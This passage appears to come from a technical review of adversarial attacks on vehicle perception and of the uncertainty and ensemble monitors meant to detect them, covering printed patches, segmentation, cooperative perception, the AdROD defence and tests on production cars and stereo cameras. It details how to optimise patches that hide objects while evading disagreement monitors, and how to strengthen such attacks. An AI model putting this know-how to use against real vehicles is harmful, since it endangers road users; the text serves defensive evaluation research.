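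A monitor can also follow objects over time. If the software has tracked a pedestrian for ten frames and the box disappears in the middle of an empty road, the disappearance is a reason to slow down. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work that looked for such inconsistencies over time, or between the two cameras of a stereo pair. But if a patch already works at the distance where the detector would first find the pedestrian, the software never starts a track, so there is no disappearance to detect. A tracker must also tolerate ordinary gaps, such as when a parked van blocks the view, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance.

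### APRICOT: printed patches and dropout variance

The largest test of dropout uncertainty against printed patches concerns detections of objects that aren't there. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) designed 60 patches, each meant to make a detector report one of ten objects, such as an apple, a person or a suitcase. They made a round and a square patch for every combination of object and detector, using three detectors: Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and the smaller SSD. Twenty volunteers photographed the printed patches with their phones in public places, indoors and outdoors, from many angles and distances. This produced 1,011 photographs, in which the patch typically filled about 2% of the image.

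Braunegg and colleagues counted a fooling event when the detector reported an object at the patch with confidence above 0.3. They excluded boxes more than twice the size of the patch because these probably showed a real object behind it. For comparison, they inserted each patch digitally into 15 ordinary photographs. The table gives the share of patches that caused at least one fooling event in the detector they were designed for.

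| Detector | Digital, intended object | Digital, any object | Photographed, intended object | Photographed, any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 89% | 17% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 70% | 6% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 78% | 3% | 29% |

The patches seem to have been much less effective after being printed and photographed, but most of the photographed patches were also far smaller than the digital ones, which covered 5% to 25% of the image. Among Faster R-CNN patches that covered less than a tenth of the image, the digital ones produced the intended object in only 7% of cases and the photographed ones in 15%, so size explains much of the loss for the intended object. Within this group, the rate of producing any object still fell from 80% for digital patches to 41% for photographed ones.

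Patches also worked on detectors they were not designed for. Photographed patches made for SSD caused a fooling event in Faster R-CNN in 39% of cases, almost as often as patches made for Faster R-CNN. But they rarely made the detector report the intended object. Square patches often made the detectors report a kite or a television, and round ones a kite or an umbrella.

To test whether uncertainty could expose these errors, Braunegg and colleagues added dropout to another version of Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to make any of the patches. They switched off half the units in the second-to-last layer and measured the variance of the class predictions over repeated passes. Extra passes need little computation because only the end of the network has to run again. Dropout at an earlier stage would have changed the selected regions in every pass, leaving no fixed set of boxes to compare.

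Braunegg and colleagues tested the monitor on 873 of the photographs, showing 54 patches. The detector reported 4,428 objects, of which 273, or 6%, were fooling events. They judged the variance effective at separating these from the other detections, but show the result only as a curve. A second score, which measured how unusual each detection's internal features were for its class, was also effective, but combining the two improved little on variance alone.

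Fooling events are a small share of all detections, so a monitor with a false alarm rate of 5% per detection would also flag about 208 of the 4,155 other detections, or one for every four photographs. Some of these would be ordinary mistakes by the detector. Braunegg and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes, and unusual examples of real objects, confuse the comparison.

The experiment shows that dropout variance can expose an attack that was designed without accounting for the monitor and that transfers imperfectly from another network. Braunegg and colleagues think the monitor worked because the fooled detector often reported an object other than the one the attacker intended, and so its output lay near a decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout removed this weakness, but nobody optimised an APRICOT patch against the monitor, by that method or any other.

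APRICOT also does not cover hidden objects. Its patches add false detections, and Braunegg and colleagues state that their method "does not address adversaries that fail to produce false positives". They apply dropout after the detector has selected its regions, so an object lost during selection is missing from every pass and no variance can be computed for it.

### Segmentation and its score for every pixel

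A segmentation network does not have the missing-score problem, because it assigns a class to every pixel. If an attack makes the network label a pedestrian as road, the pedestrian's pixels still have an uncertainty estimate.

Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, used this property to detect attacks on images from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from German cities. They averaged three measures over all pixels: the entropy, one minus the highest class probability, and a measure of the gap between the two most likely classes. They gave simple detectors these averages and the average probability of each class. One detector only compared the average entropy with a threshold. They trained another on images altered by a single weak attack and did not use that attack in the tests.

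One attack deletes pedestrians by giving each pedestrian pixel the class of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel, and it leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. For one network, the best detector correctly classified 96.89% of images as attacked or unattacked, although only about 15% of pixels were misclassified after the attack.

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) extended the tests to five networks and more attacks, and reported an average accuracy of 89.36%. That figure uses the best threshold for each test, which a designer would not know in advance. It also means that more than one image in ten is misclassified. If the errors fell equally on attacked and unattacked images, a detector checking ten camera frames a second would raise about one false alarm every second.

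The attack detectors did worst against a strong multi-step attack with no particular target. It made the network label large areas as just a few classes, often with low uncertainty. In the 2023 study, the average uncertainty of these images fell below that of unattacked ones, so a detector that flags only high uncertainty would have missed them. Detection was also weaker on transformers, a newer type of network that was harder to attack.

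Neither study includes an adaptive attack. Maag and Fischer assume that their detector is "kept secret or not attacked", and the later study also assumes secrecy. Evaluators should instead assume that attackers know about the detector and target it. In the 2023 study, the pedestrian attack stopped altering a pixel's prediction once the target class reached a probability of 75%. With two possible classes, that leaves an entropy of 0.56, close to the maximum of 0.69. Continuing to 99% would reduce it to 0.06. An attacker could make this change without any access to the detector, and Ledda and colleagues have already lowered the entropy of whole segmentation maps.

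Averaging entropy over the whole image can also mask an attack on a small region. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels in an image of 512 by 1,024. If the attack raises the entropy of those pixels by 0.7, the image average rises by only 0.0013, which ordinary variation between scenes would easily hide. Maag and colleagues also tried a small network that takes the complete uncertainty map as input and could in principle detect such a local change. For a vehicle, it would make sense to score the road ahead separately, since an error there matters more than one in the sky.

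### Uncertainty in cooperative perception

In cooperative perception, vehicles exchange sensor data or intermediate features from their networks, so one vehicle can detect objects that are visible only to another. A malicious participant can therefore attack the others by sending altered data, without placing anything in the scene.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Collaborative Object Detection Under Adversarial Attacks*, developed a defence for this setting called TUQCP. It trains the detector on attacked data and adds an output σ that estimates the error in the position of each box. For a position error e, the added training loss is

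e² / (2σ²) + log σ

This loss is smallest when σ equals the size of the error, so the network learns to output a large σ where its error is likely to be large. Conformal prediction then rescales σ.

Huang and colleagues tested the defence, TUQCP, in simulated traffic with two attackers among six participants. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The attack reduced the score of one detector, DiscoNet, from 70.8 to 25.3. TUQCP raised DiscoNet's score under attack to 47.7, but lowered its score without an attack by about 16 points, to 54.5.

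These results show that the boxes became more accurate, but not whether σ is high where errors remain. Huang and colleagues even aim to reduce the estimated uncertainty under attack. That makes sense where the boxes have become accurate, but a monitor needs high uncertainty wherever they are still inaccurate. σ also can't reveal a hidden object, because it describes a box and a hidden object has none.

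Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the system, including the uncertainty output, but none of their three attacks is designed to lower σ. The main attack maximises only the classification error, and the two variants use the position error, alone or combined with the classification error.

Very few published attacks appear to be optimised against the uncertainty that a detector reports with its boxes, whether that uncertainty comes from dropout, a separate output or conformal prediction. The closest tests are of defences that look for the patch itself. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019), a separate network could detect patches that hide objects until the attackers added that network to their objective. The new patches fooled both it and the object detector, and hid objects about as well as before. *Revisiting Adversarial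 Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks bypassed many such defences, though one, called PAD, remained largely unaffected. Uncertainty monitors for detectors have not yet been tested in a comparable way, so their good results against attacks not designed to evade them are weak evidence that they would withstand an attacker who knows about them.

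## Printed patches that must hide an object and keep an ensemble in agreement

To evade a monitor that compares several detectors at every candidate location, a printed patch must hide the object from all of them at once. The same fixed print must do this as the camera moves.

### What a printed pattern has to survive

An attacker who edits pixels can compute a new change for every image, but one who prints a patch can't adjust it as the vehicle approaches, even though the patch looks different in every frame.

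Distance removes fine detail. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied decals for vehicle roofs seen from the air. They count how many cells of the printed pattern fall within one camera pixel:

ρ = R · g / s

Here R is the number of cells along one side of the pattern, s is the length of that side in metres, and g is the width that one pixel covers. For 256 cells on a two-metre panel, at 5.6 cm per pixel, ρ is 7.2. The camera records the pattern at about 36 pixels across, and texture finer than a pixel blurs into its surroundings.

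Printing limits the colours a patch can use, so Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and restricted the optimiser to those their printer could reproduce. In simulation, this made the patch stronger against three of six segmentation networks and weaker against some other models. The printed decals had no detectable effect, but the upper confidence bound on their success rate was 13.3%, so the 12.1% found in simulation remains possible. Much of the apparent success against detectors came just from having an object stuck to the vehicle, so an evaluator should always test an ordinary print of the same size for comparison.

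A patch also has to work in many frames, because driving software rarely acts on a single one. If a vehicle brakes once it has detected a stop sign in three frames, a patch that hides the sign in 78% of 20 frames still leaves about four detections, enough to make the vehicle brake. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) designs patterned clothing to hide pedestrians from roadside detectors, using an objective that penalises a detection more heavily when it interrupts a long run of misses. The longest gap in a pedestrian's track grew from 10 frames to 74 on one tracker that depends on a detector, but only from 6 to 8 on a tracker that matches appearance without a detector.

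### Optimising over random transformations

The standard way to make a patch robust is expectation over transformation. The attacker simulates the conditions that the patch will meet and minimises the average loss over them:

minimise over p: E[ L(f(t(p))) ], with t drawn from T

Here p is the pattern, f is the detector and L is a loss that falls as the object disappears. Each t is a random combination of distance, angle, lighting and background, drawn from a chosen distribution T. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* explains that the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it at each step by averaging over a few random draws, as in attacks on randomised defences.

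The result is only as good as the simulated conditions. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, warn that the average result across those conditions can improve while the detector still finds the object in the plain camera image, so they count a success only on the plain image.

### A third demand on the same pattern

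Hiding the object and surviving the camera are already two demands. An attacker who also wants to keep an ensemble in agreement adds its variance to the objective:

minimise over p: E[ H(t(p)) + λ · U(t(p)) ] + μ · R(p)

H is the detectors' average objectness for the object, U is the variance of their objectness scores, and R penalises colours that won't print. The weights λ and μ set how much agreement and printability matter.

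An attacker limited to small pixel changes can meet extra demands by increasing the distortion. With a patch, the attacker has to increase its size instead, because every cell can already take any printable colour. In digital tests by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, enlarging the patch from 3.7% to 14.8% of the image raised success against YOLOv5 from 48% to 71%, and against Faster R-CNN from 66% to 80%. Those tests measured success against one detector at a time and did not require detectors to agree.

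The variance term can also obstruct the search. Suppose two detectors both find a stop sign, and the patch fools one before the other. With λ set to 5 and printability left out, the objective takes these values:

| Stage | Objectness scores | Average | Variance | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both find the sign | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| One is fooled | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| Both are fooled | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

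Fooling only the first detector makes the objective worse, so a gradient-based search may never move beyond the first row. But the last row is best for both hiding the sign and keeping the detectors in agreement, since two detectors that both miss the sign also agree. The two aims therefore conflict only during the search, provided that some pattern fools both detectors.

### New detectors for every frame

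The closest published test of this conflict is *AdROD*, a defence that Wu, Guo and colleagues presented in August 2026. It replaces the fixed ensemble with detectors that it generates while driving. In its continuous mode, AdROD-I, it processes each frame as follows:

1. It draws ten secret vectors of random noise. A small generator network turns each vector into changes to the weights of a base YOLO detector. The same vector sets an order for shuffling the pixels within every 4 × 4 block of the image.
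2. Each of the ten detectors processes its own shuffled copy of the frame.
3. For every candidate location, the software computes the variance of the ten objectness scores.
4. It keeps every box with a confidence of at least 0.5. It also keeps less confident boxes if they rank among the ten with the highest variance.
5. It discards boxes below a confidence of 0.3, removes duplicates and adds whatever the base detector finds in the unshuffled frame.

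Step 4 relies on how much the ten generated detectors disagree about weak detections. Around a patched object, some detectors still respond and others don't, so the variance in their scores is high. Ordinary false detections tend to get more similar scores from all ten. AdROD-I therefore uses high variance to put a suspected patched object back on the list of objects, whereas an uncertainty monitor would use it to raise an alarm. Because AdROD-I has no alarm, it gives no warning when an attack succeeds.

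The generator was trained only on unattacked images, so the defence doesn't depend on knowing particular patches. In a test that kept every box from every generated detector, a patch succeeded on 61% of stop signs when only the weights varied, 50% when only the shuffling varied, and 20% when both varied. Here and below, an attack succeeds if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or places its box badly.

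The protection reduces accuracy only slightly but requires a lot of computation. Mean average precision on ordinary photographs fell from 56.2 to 54.1 out of 100. On an embedded computer of the kind used in robots, the frame rate fell from 66.9 to 5.4 frames a second.

### Results on the road

Wu and colleagues printed a patch from SysAdv, an earlier attack optimised for sign sizes recorded on real drives, and attached it to a stop sign on a private road. A vehicle with a camera approached from 20 metres. Without a defence, the patch had no effect until the vehicle was 12 metres away. It then succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. Its success rate fell to 46% in the last few metres because such close views had been rare in the simulated conditions.

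AdROD-I cut the attack's average success rate over the approach to 2.5%. A detector trained on patched stop signs did about as well, but one trained on patched people did much worse, which supports using a defence that needs no examples of the attack.

The second road test was less favourable. In a vehicle security challenge, a third party recorded a car driving at 20 km/h with a wide-angle camera, which made the sign look smaller. Wu and colleagues had prepared two versions of the patch, for different image resolutions.

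| Patch | Undefended | AdROD-I | AdROD-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised at high resolution | 76% | 31% | 35% |
| Optimised at low resolution | 72% | 22% | 34% |

The defence still removed more than half of the failures, but many more remained than on the private road. The published fractions match counts out of 29 and 32 frames, which would be about three seconds of driving per patch. If so, a single frame changes a rate by about three percentage points.

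AdROD-II, the second mode, saves computation by running only the base detector until a tracked object suddenly disappears. A Kalman filter, which predicts each object's next position from its earlier movement, distinguishes a sudden loss from the gradual shrinking of an object that recedes or passes behind something. After three missed frames, the software generates detectors one at a time until one finds the object near its predicted position. The average attack success rate on the private road was 5.8%. AdROD-II ran at 68.7 frames per second without an attack and averaged 13.9 during one.

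This mode works only if the system has already tracked the object. On the private road it could track the sign first, because the patch had no effect beyond 12 metres. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a patch that worked from the first sighting and never let the sign reappear would not trigger the defence. They suggest running the generated detectors periodically to cover this case. If AdROD-II can't recover a lost object for some time, it issues a warning and switches the extra detectors off. A designer could make that warning work as a conventional alarm by connecting it to the vehicle's fallback.

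Wu and colleagues also simulated complete stops, in which the vehicle braked once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. Neither mode missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I missed none, but AdROD-II occasionally missed one because too few frames remained to build a track and detect its loss. AdROD-I also missed none when perception ran at only 5 frames a second, close to its measured speed.

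None of these patches was an adaptive attack. Wu and colleagues tested adaptive attacks separately, on digitally applied patches.

### What an attacker gains from knowing the generator

For the first adaptive attack, Wu and colleagues optimised the usual hiding objective, averaged over the base detector and a set of surrogate detectors built from parts of the defence. The attacker could know everything except the noise drawn at run time. The table shows success rates on stop signs with two and ten surrogates.

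| Attacker's knowledge | Undefended, 2 surrogates | AdROD-I, 2 surrogates | Undefended, 10 surrogates | AdROD-I, 10 surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base detector and earlier generated weights | 62.5% | 24.1% | 32.6% | 18.4% |
| Base detector and generator | 62.1% | 25.7% | 22.2% | 15.3% |
| All of these | 62.8% | 24.5% | 23.4% | 16.9% |

A patch optimised on the base detector alone succeeded on 72.8% of signs without the defence and 19.5% with it. Knowing the generator therefore raised success against the defence by only about six percentage points, to 25.7%.

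The second adaptive attack started from that strongest setting and added a penalty on the variance between the surrogates' objectness scores. A lower variance should keep the hidden sign out of the ten highest-ranked boxes. Wu and colleagues tried six weights between 0.1 and 100, and all of them made the patch less successful against AdROD-I than no penalty did. Large weights also weakened it against the undefended detector. They think the optimisation is impeded because hiding the object conflicts with making the detectors respond alike.

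### A strong defence or a weak attack

The example with two detectors shows that hiding the object and keeping the ensemble in agreement conflict during the search, but it doesn't prove that no pattern can do both. Carlini and Wagner also failed when they included the variance in their objective, and beat the dropout detector after they removed it.

The penalty may also target the wrong part of the defence. Step 5 discards any box that no generated detector scores above 0.3, however much the detectors disagree about it, so an attacker who keeps every score that low doesn't need to lower the variance separately. The rank matters only for boxes with a confidence between 0.3 and 0.5.

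The first attack, which had no variance term, fails two of the usual checks for a weak attack. With ten surrogates, its patches fooled the undefended detector on only 22.2% of signs, although that detector was part of the objective. They also did worse against AdROD-I (15.3%) than a patch made without knowledge of it (19.5%). An attacker with full knowledge could always use that other patch, so 15.3% can't be the best such an attacker can do.

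AdROD-I's merging step helps explain these results. The defence normally keeps whatever the base detector finds, so a patch has to fool the base detector as well as the generated ones. A patch that fools the base detector on 22.2% of signs can therefore beat the whole defence on little more than 22.2%, however well it fools the ten generated detectors. Dividing each patch's success rate with the defence by its rate without the defence gives the share of base-detector failures that also got past the generated detectors. This share is about 27% for the ignorant patch, 41% with two surrogates and 69% with ten.

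On this reading, the ten-surrogate patches fooled the generated detectors but lost effectiveness against the base detector. If the objective weighted all detectors equally, the base detector's weight fell from a third to an eleventh when the number of surrogates rose from two to ten. In that case, a different weighting might recover much of the loss. But detectors miss some small or obscured signs even without a patch, and these signs would raise the 69% share when overall rates are low. Success rates for unpatched signs would show how much of that share they account for.

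Wu and colleagues reason that adding surrogates makes it harder to find one patch that works on all of them. That could be true for a small pattern that has to work under ten different pixel shuffles. In studies of classifiers, however, attacks transferred better with more surrogates. In *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023), going from two surrogates to four raised average success on other models by around 20%. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that success keeps rising with the number of surrogates, across seven target models.

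The most relevant precedent is *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022), which studies another randomised defence, a classifier that averages its predictions over randomly blurred, recoloured and otherwise altered copies of an image. The paper treats the classifier as an ensemble with unlimited members, where an attack built on some members has to transfer to the rest. AdROD has the same structure. Standard expectation over transformation reduced the classifier's accuracy from 89% to 71%, which made the defence look strong, but the paper's improved attack reduced it to 6%.

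The difference came from noise in the gradient. After T steps, the error of such a search shrinks roughly as

1/T + σ/√T

where σ measures how much the gradient varies between random draws. When σ is large, the second term dominates, and halving the error takes four times as many steps. Sitawarin and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging the network's raw outputs before computing the loss, and by favouring gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections. They also used momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step so that random fluctuations partly cancel out. Even so, the attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off.

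The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack fell only from 34% to 30%. These attacks could also alter every pixel, while a patch covers only part of a sign. The precedent is a reason to repeat the AdROD test with a better optimiser, but the outcome cannot be predicted from it.

### An attack that would settle the question

A decisive test would separate three possible causes of failure: the optimiser, the size of the pattern and the secret noise.

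The evaluator should first hold the noise constant, so that the attacker faces the base detector and ten known ones. The objective should leave out the variance and, like Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, stop rewarding progress on any detector that already scores the sign well below 0.3. The search should start from a patch that already fools the base detector, use the noise-reducing methods of Sitawarin and colleagues, and run until more steps make no difference. The evaluator should report success on each of the eleven detectors separately.

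If the attack fails, the evaluator should enlarge the patch. If the success rate doesn't approach 100% by the time the patch covers the whole sign, the optimiser is at fault. If a large patch works but a small one doesn't, the attack is limited by patch area, and the size of the smallest successful patch is a useful measure of the defence's strength.

Next, the evaluator should draw fresh noise at every optimisation step and test on draws the attack has never used. If a patch beats ten known detectors but not new ones, that would be good evidence that the secret noise protects the vehicle. The evaluator should then put the final patch on a real sign and count each complete approach as one attempt. Until someone runs such a test, 25.7% is the highest success rate any attack on AdROD-I has reached in this setting, and AdROD-I could be more vulnerable than that.

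### What transfer between detectors says about disagreement

Studies that try a patch made for one detector on others indicate when the members of an ensemble are likely to disagree.

In tests by Huang, Ren and colleagues, a pattern optimised on YOLOv5 fooled the older YOLOv2 in 87% of cases, but patterns made on YOLO detectors fooled Faster R-CNN in only 4% to 30%. If a pattern fools YOLOv5 about 90% of the time, YOLOv5 and YOLOv2 would disagree in 3% to 23% of cases, and YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN in at least 60%. Similar detectors in an ensemble would therefore often all miss the pedestrian, while disagreement in a mixed ensemble would usually raise an alarm.

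The second half of that conclusion is uncertain, because in another comparison in the same paper, a pattern made on YOLOv2 fooled Faster R-CNN 79% of the time. Transfer is also uneven. Patterns made on D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, fooled YOLO detectors about 74% of the time, so an attacker who doesn't know the ensemble can improve the chance of success by choosing the surrogate well.

If attackers do know it, they can optimise against different designs at the same time. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called AdvAD. The table gives mean average precision on COCO photographs with digitally applied patches, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

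| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.9 | 47.0 | 56.9 |
| Made on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
| Made on YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1 | 33.9 | 21.0 |
| Made on all three | 22.9 | 29.4 | 30.7 |

The patch optimised on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN also lowered SSD's score by 25 points, although SSD was not used in the optimisation. Mixing architectures therefore gives only partial protection. Adding the third detector to the optimisation made the patch slightly stronger on average, unlike the increase from two surrogates to ten in the AdROD test. There was still a trade-off between detectors, since SSD scored 21.0 when the patch was optimised on SSD and YOLOv5 alone, and 30.7 when Faster R-CNN was added.

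AdvAD's weighting rule lowers the influence of whichever detector has the largest loss, which is the one the patch fools least. An attacker trying to avoid disagreement would concentrate on that detector instead, so AdvAD isn't designed to produce agreement. Removing the rule changed no score by more than 0.4 points. Zhu and colleagues also printed their patches, but they show the results only as example pictures.

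*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents TriPatch, which is optimised on one detector at a time. It lowers the confidence of pedestrian boxes, shifts them away from the pedestrian and disturbs the step that removes duplicate boxes. Yan and colleagues tried every pairing of eight detectors, and average precision stayed below 45, on a scale where the unattacked detector scores 100 by definition. The table's labels are inconsistent with the text about which detector each patch was made on and which it was tested on. If the text is right, patches made on YOLO detectors left Faster R-CNN with 32 to 44 on one dataset, compared with 28 for a patch made on Faster R-CNN itself. The printed version worked on volunteers at angles up to 30 degrees and at distances of 0.5 to 1.5 metres, which are far too short for a vehicle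 to brake.

Some attackers don't need a surrogate. PatchBandit, the method of MohajerAnsari and colleagues, uses only the confidence scores that the target detector returns when queried. It tries small random changes to the pattern, keeps moving in the directions that lower the score, and enlarges the patch when progress stalls. An attack counts as successful if confidence in the original top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or less. PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images for YOLOv5, 89.7% for Faster R-CNN and 59.1% for YOLOS, a transformer. The paper gives the median number of queries for YOLOv5 as 1,079 in one place and 49 in another.

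These rates are weak evidence of how well a printed patch would work, because PatchBandit makes and positions a new patch for every image. Its success criterion also doesn't require the object to disappear. In one example, a boat was classified as a cat with 92% confidence. MohajerAnsari and colleagues photographed a printed patch on bottles four times. The detector reported a chair, a television monitor and, twice, a bottle with a misplaced box. It still produced a box in all four cases, so an uncertainty monitor would have had a score to check.

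None of these transfer studies shows how often detectors fail together. Suppose a patch hides a pedestrian from each of two detectors in 70% of frames. The detectors may miss the pedestrian in the same frames and never disagree, or both miss in only 40% of frames and disagree in the other 60%. The success rates are the same, but a disagreement monitor would be useless in the first case and raise frequent alarms in the second. Researchers who have saved each detector's output can count the joint misses frame by frame without running a new attack.

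## What has been tested on commercial vehicles, cameras and robots

Researchers can read every score inside a detector they built themselves, but someone testing a production car from outside usually sees only the dashboard and the car's movements, which may not reveal whether a monitor raised an alarm. For each test, it therefore matters whether the system was a commercial product, was moving, and changed its behaviour, and whether anyone recorded an uncertainty score or an alarm. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, lists limited real-world testing among the field's gaps.

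### Early tests on driver-assistance systems

In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab placed three small stickers on a road surface, and a Tesla on Autopilot followed them towards the oncoming lane. In 2020, researchers at McAfee used a strip of black tape to lengthen the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The Mobileye camera system in 2016 Teslas read the sign as 85 mph, and a car with cruise control on began to accelerate.

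Also in 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues fooled Tesla and Mobileye systems with projected images they called phantoms. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by "phantoms"* explains that such systems ignore anything that appears too briefly, so that dirt on a lens doesn't trigger a reaction. The Mobileye system reacted to a phantom after about 125 milliseconds, the time a car takes to travel two metres at 60 km/h. A minimum duration works like a very simple monitor, and an attacker can defeat it by projecting the image for longer.

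### Traffic signs and four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) report the broadest test of commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four cars and tested whether published hiding attacks could stop the cars from recognising a sign. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

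Wang and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks and optimised each on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patches for each type of sign. They drove towards the signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in bright afternoon sun, three times for each combination of patch, car and sign. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it, either before the car reached a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. Without a patch, every car displayed every sign it supported.

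| Car and sign | Patches that hid the sign | Sign remembered after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, whereas the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% when a patch was transferred to an unfamiliar model. Both successful patches worked on all three drives. One came from a method whose original paper reported only 18.9% success on unfamiliar models. The method with the best published rate, 89.8%, had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car but failed on all four cars here.

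Three drives per combination are too few to rule out an attack that works some of the time. A patch that hides the sign on 40% of drives would fail three times in a row about 22% of the time. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by the five possible brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands.

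The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove the car past where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Object tracking typically keeps a lost object for no more than three seconds, but these three cars stored the sign and its location until they had passed it.

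This memory makes a sign harder to hide and a false sign easier to plant. Suppose a car has n separate chances to detect a sign during its approach, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. Then

P(sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(false sign is stored) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a system has ten independent chances to detect a sign and remembers any sign it detects. An attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time at each chance then succeeds over the whole approach only 35% of the time, while an attack that creates a false sign 10% of the time succeeds in 65% of approaches. In practice, a patch that works at one moment often works at the next, so the gap is smaller. Wang and colleagues reassessed earlier hiding attacks with a measure that accounts for this memory, and some success rates fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less.

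Memory can't fully explain why the patches failed, though. Car 1 dropped the sign from memory within 20 seconds and still resisted all six patches, while Car 2 kept stop signs in memory and was the only car fooled. The two successful patches must have kept Car 2 from storing a detection throughout the approach, which takes about 22 seconds over 50 metres at 5 mph. At 25 mph, the same approach takes less than five seconds, so the car has fewer chances to detect the sign. The slow drives may therefore have made the cars look more robust than they would be on a street.

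Memory also affects how reliable an uncertainty monitor has to be. If the car stores every detection that the monitor accepts, the attack needs only one false sign with a low uncertainty score. A monitor that flags 95% of frames showing a false sign would still miss at least one of ten such frames about 40% of the time, assuming its errors are independent across frames. When the attack hides a real sign, memory helps the defender, because a single correct detection at any point defeats the attack.

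### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

Several attacks published in 2026 corrupt the sensor's data before any network receives it. This is a problem for monitors that rely on disagreement within an ensemble, because every member gets the same corrupted input.

A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side. If the point shifts by d pixels between them, its distance is

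Z = f · b / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and b is the distance between the two lenses. On a repeating pattern, the software can match a stripe in one image with the wrong stripe in the other. For example, with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 8.4 pixels. If the pattern repeats every 3 pixels, shifts of 5.4 and 11.4 pixels match about equally well, and they correspond to distances of 15.6 and 7.4 metres.

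In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used such patterns on two commercial cameras, the ZED 2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED 2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The weakness also affected two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with lidar.

According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a real car at a controlled test site, and part of the car then appeared closer than it was. An attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. The tests at speeds up to 40 km/h took place only in CARLA, a driving simulator.

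Earlier work shows that the weakness predates this attack and that not every repeating pattern exploits it. In *DoubleStar* (2021), beams of light created false nearby obstacles because the software matched two different bright spots as one object. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a simply repeated pattern had almost no effect, as the estimated distance was 7.1 metres and the true distance was 7 metres.

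A monitor can miss a false match if it scores only how closely the two image regions resemble each other, because that score can remain good at the wrong distance. Comparing the best match with the next-best one should reveal the ambiguity. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a defence that uses similarity scores to detect and suppress the false distances.

An attacker who wants the car to brake unnecessarily doesn't have to evade the monitor, since an alarm may also make the car slow down or stop. Making a real obstacle appear 20 metres farther away is more dangerous, and it works only if the monitor doesn't raise an alarm.

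### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light, which helps vehicles detect pedestrians at night and in fog. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) attacked three commercial camera models with a cheap reptile heater that reaches 240 °C and emits radiation people can't see.

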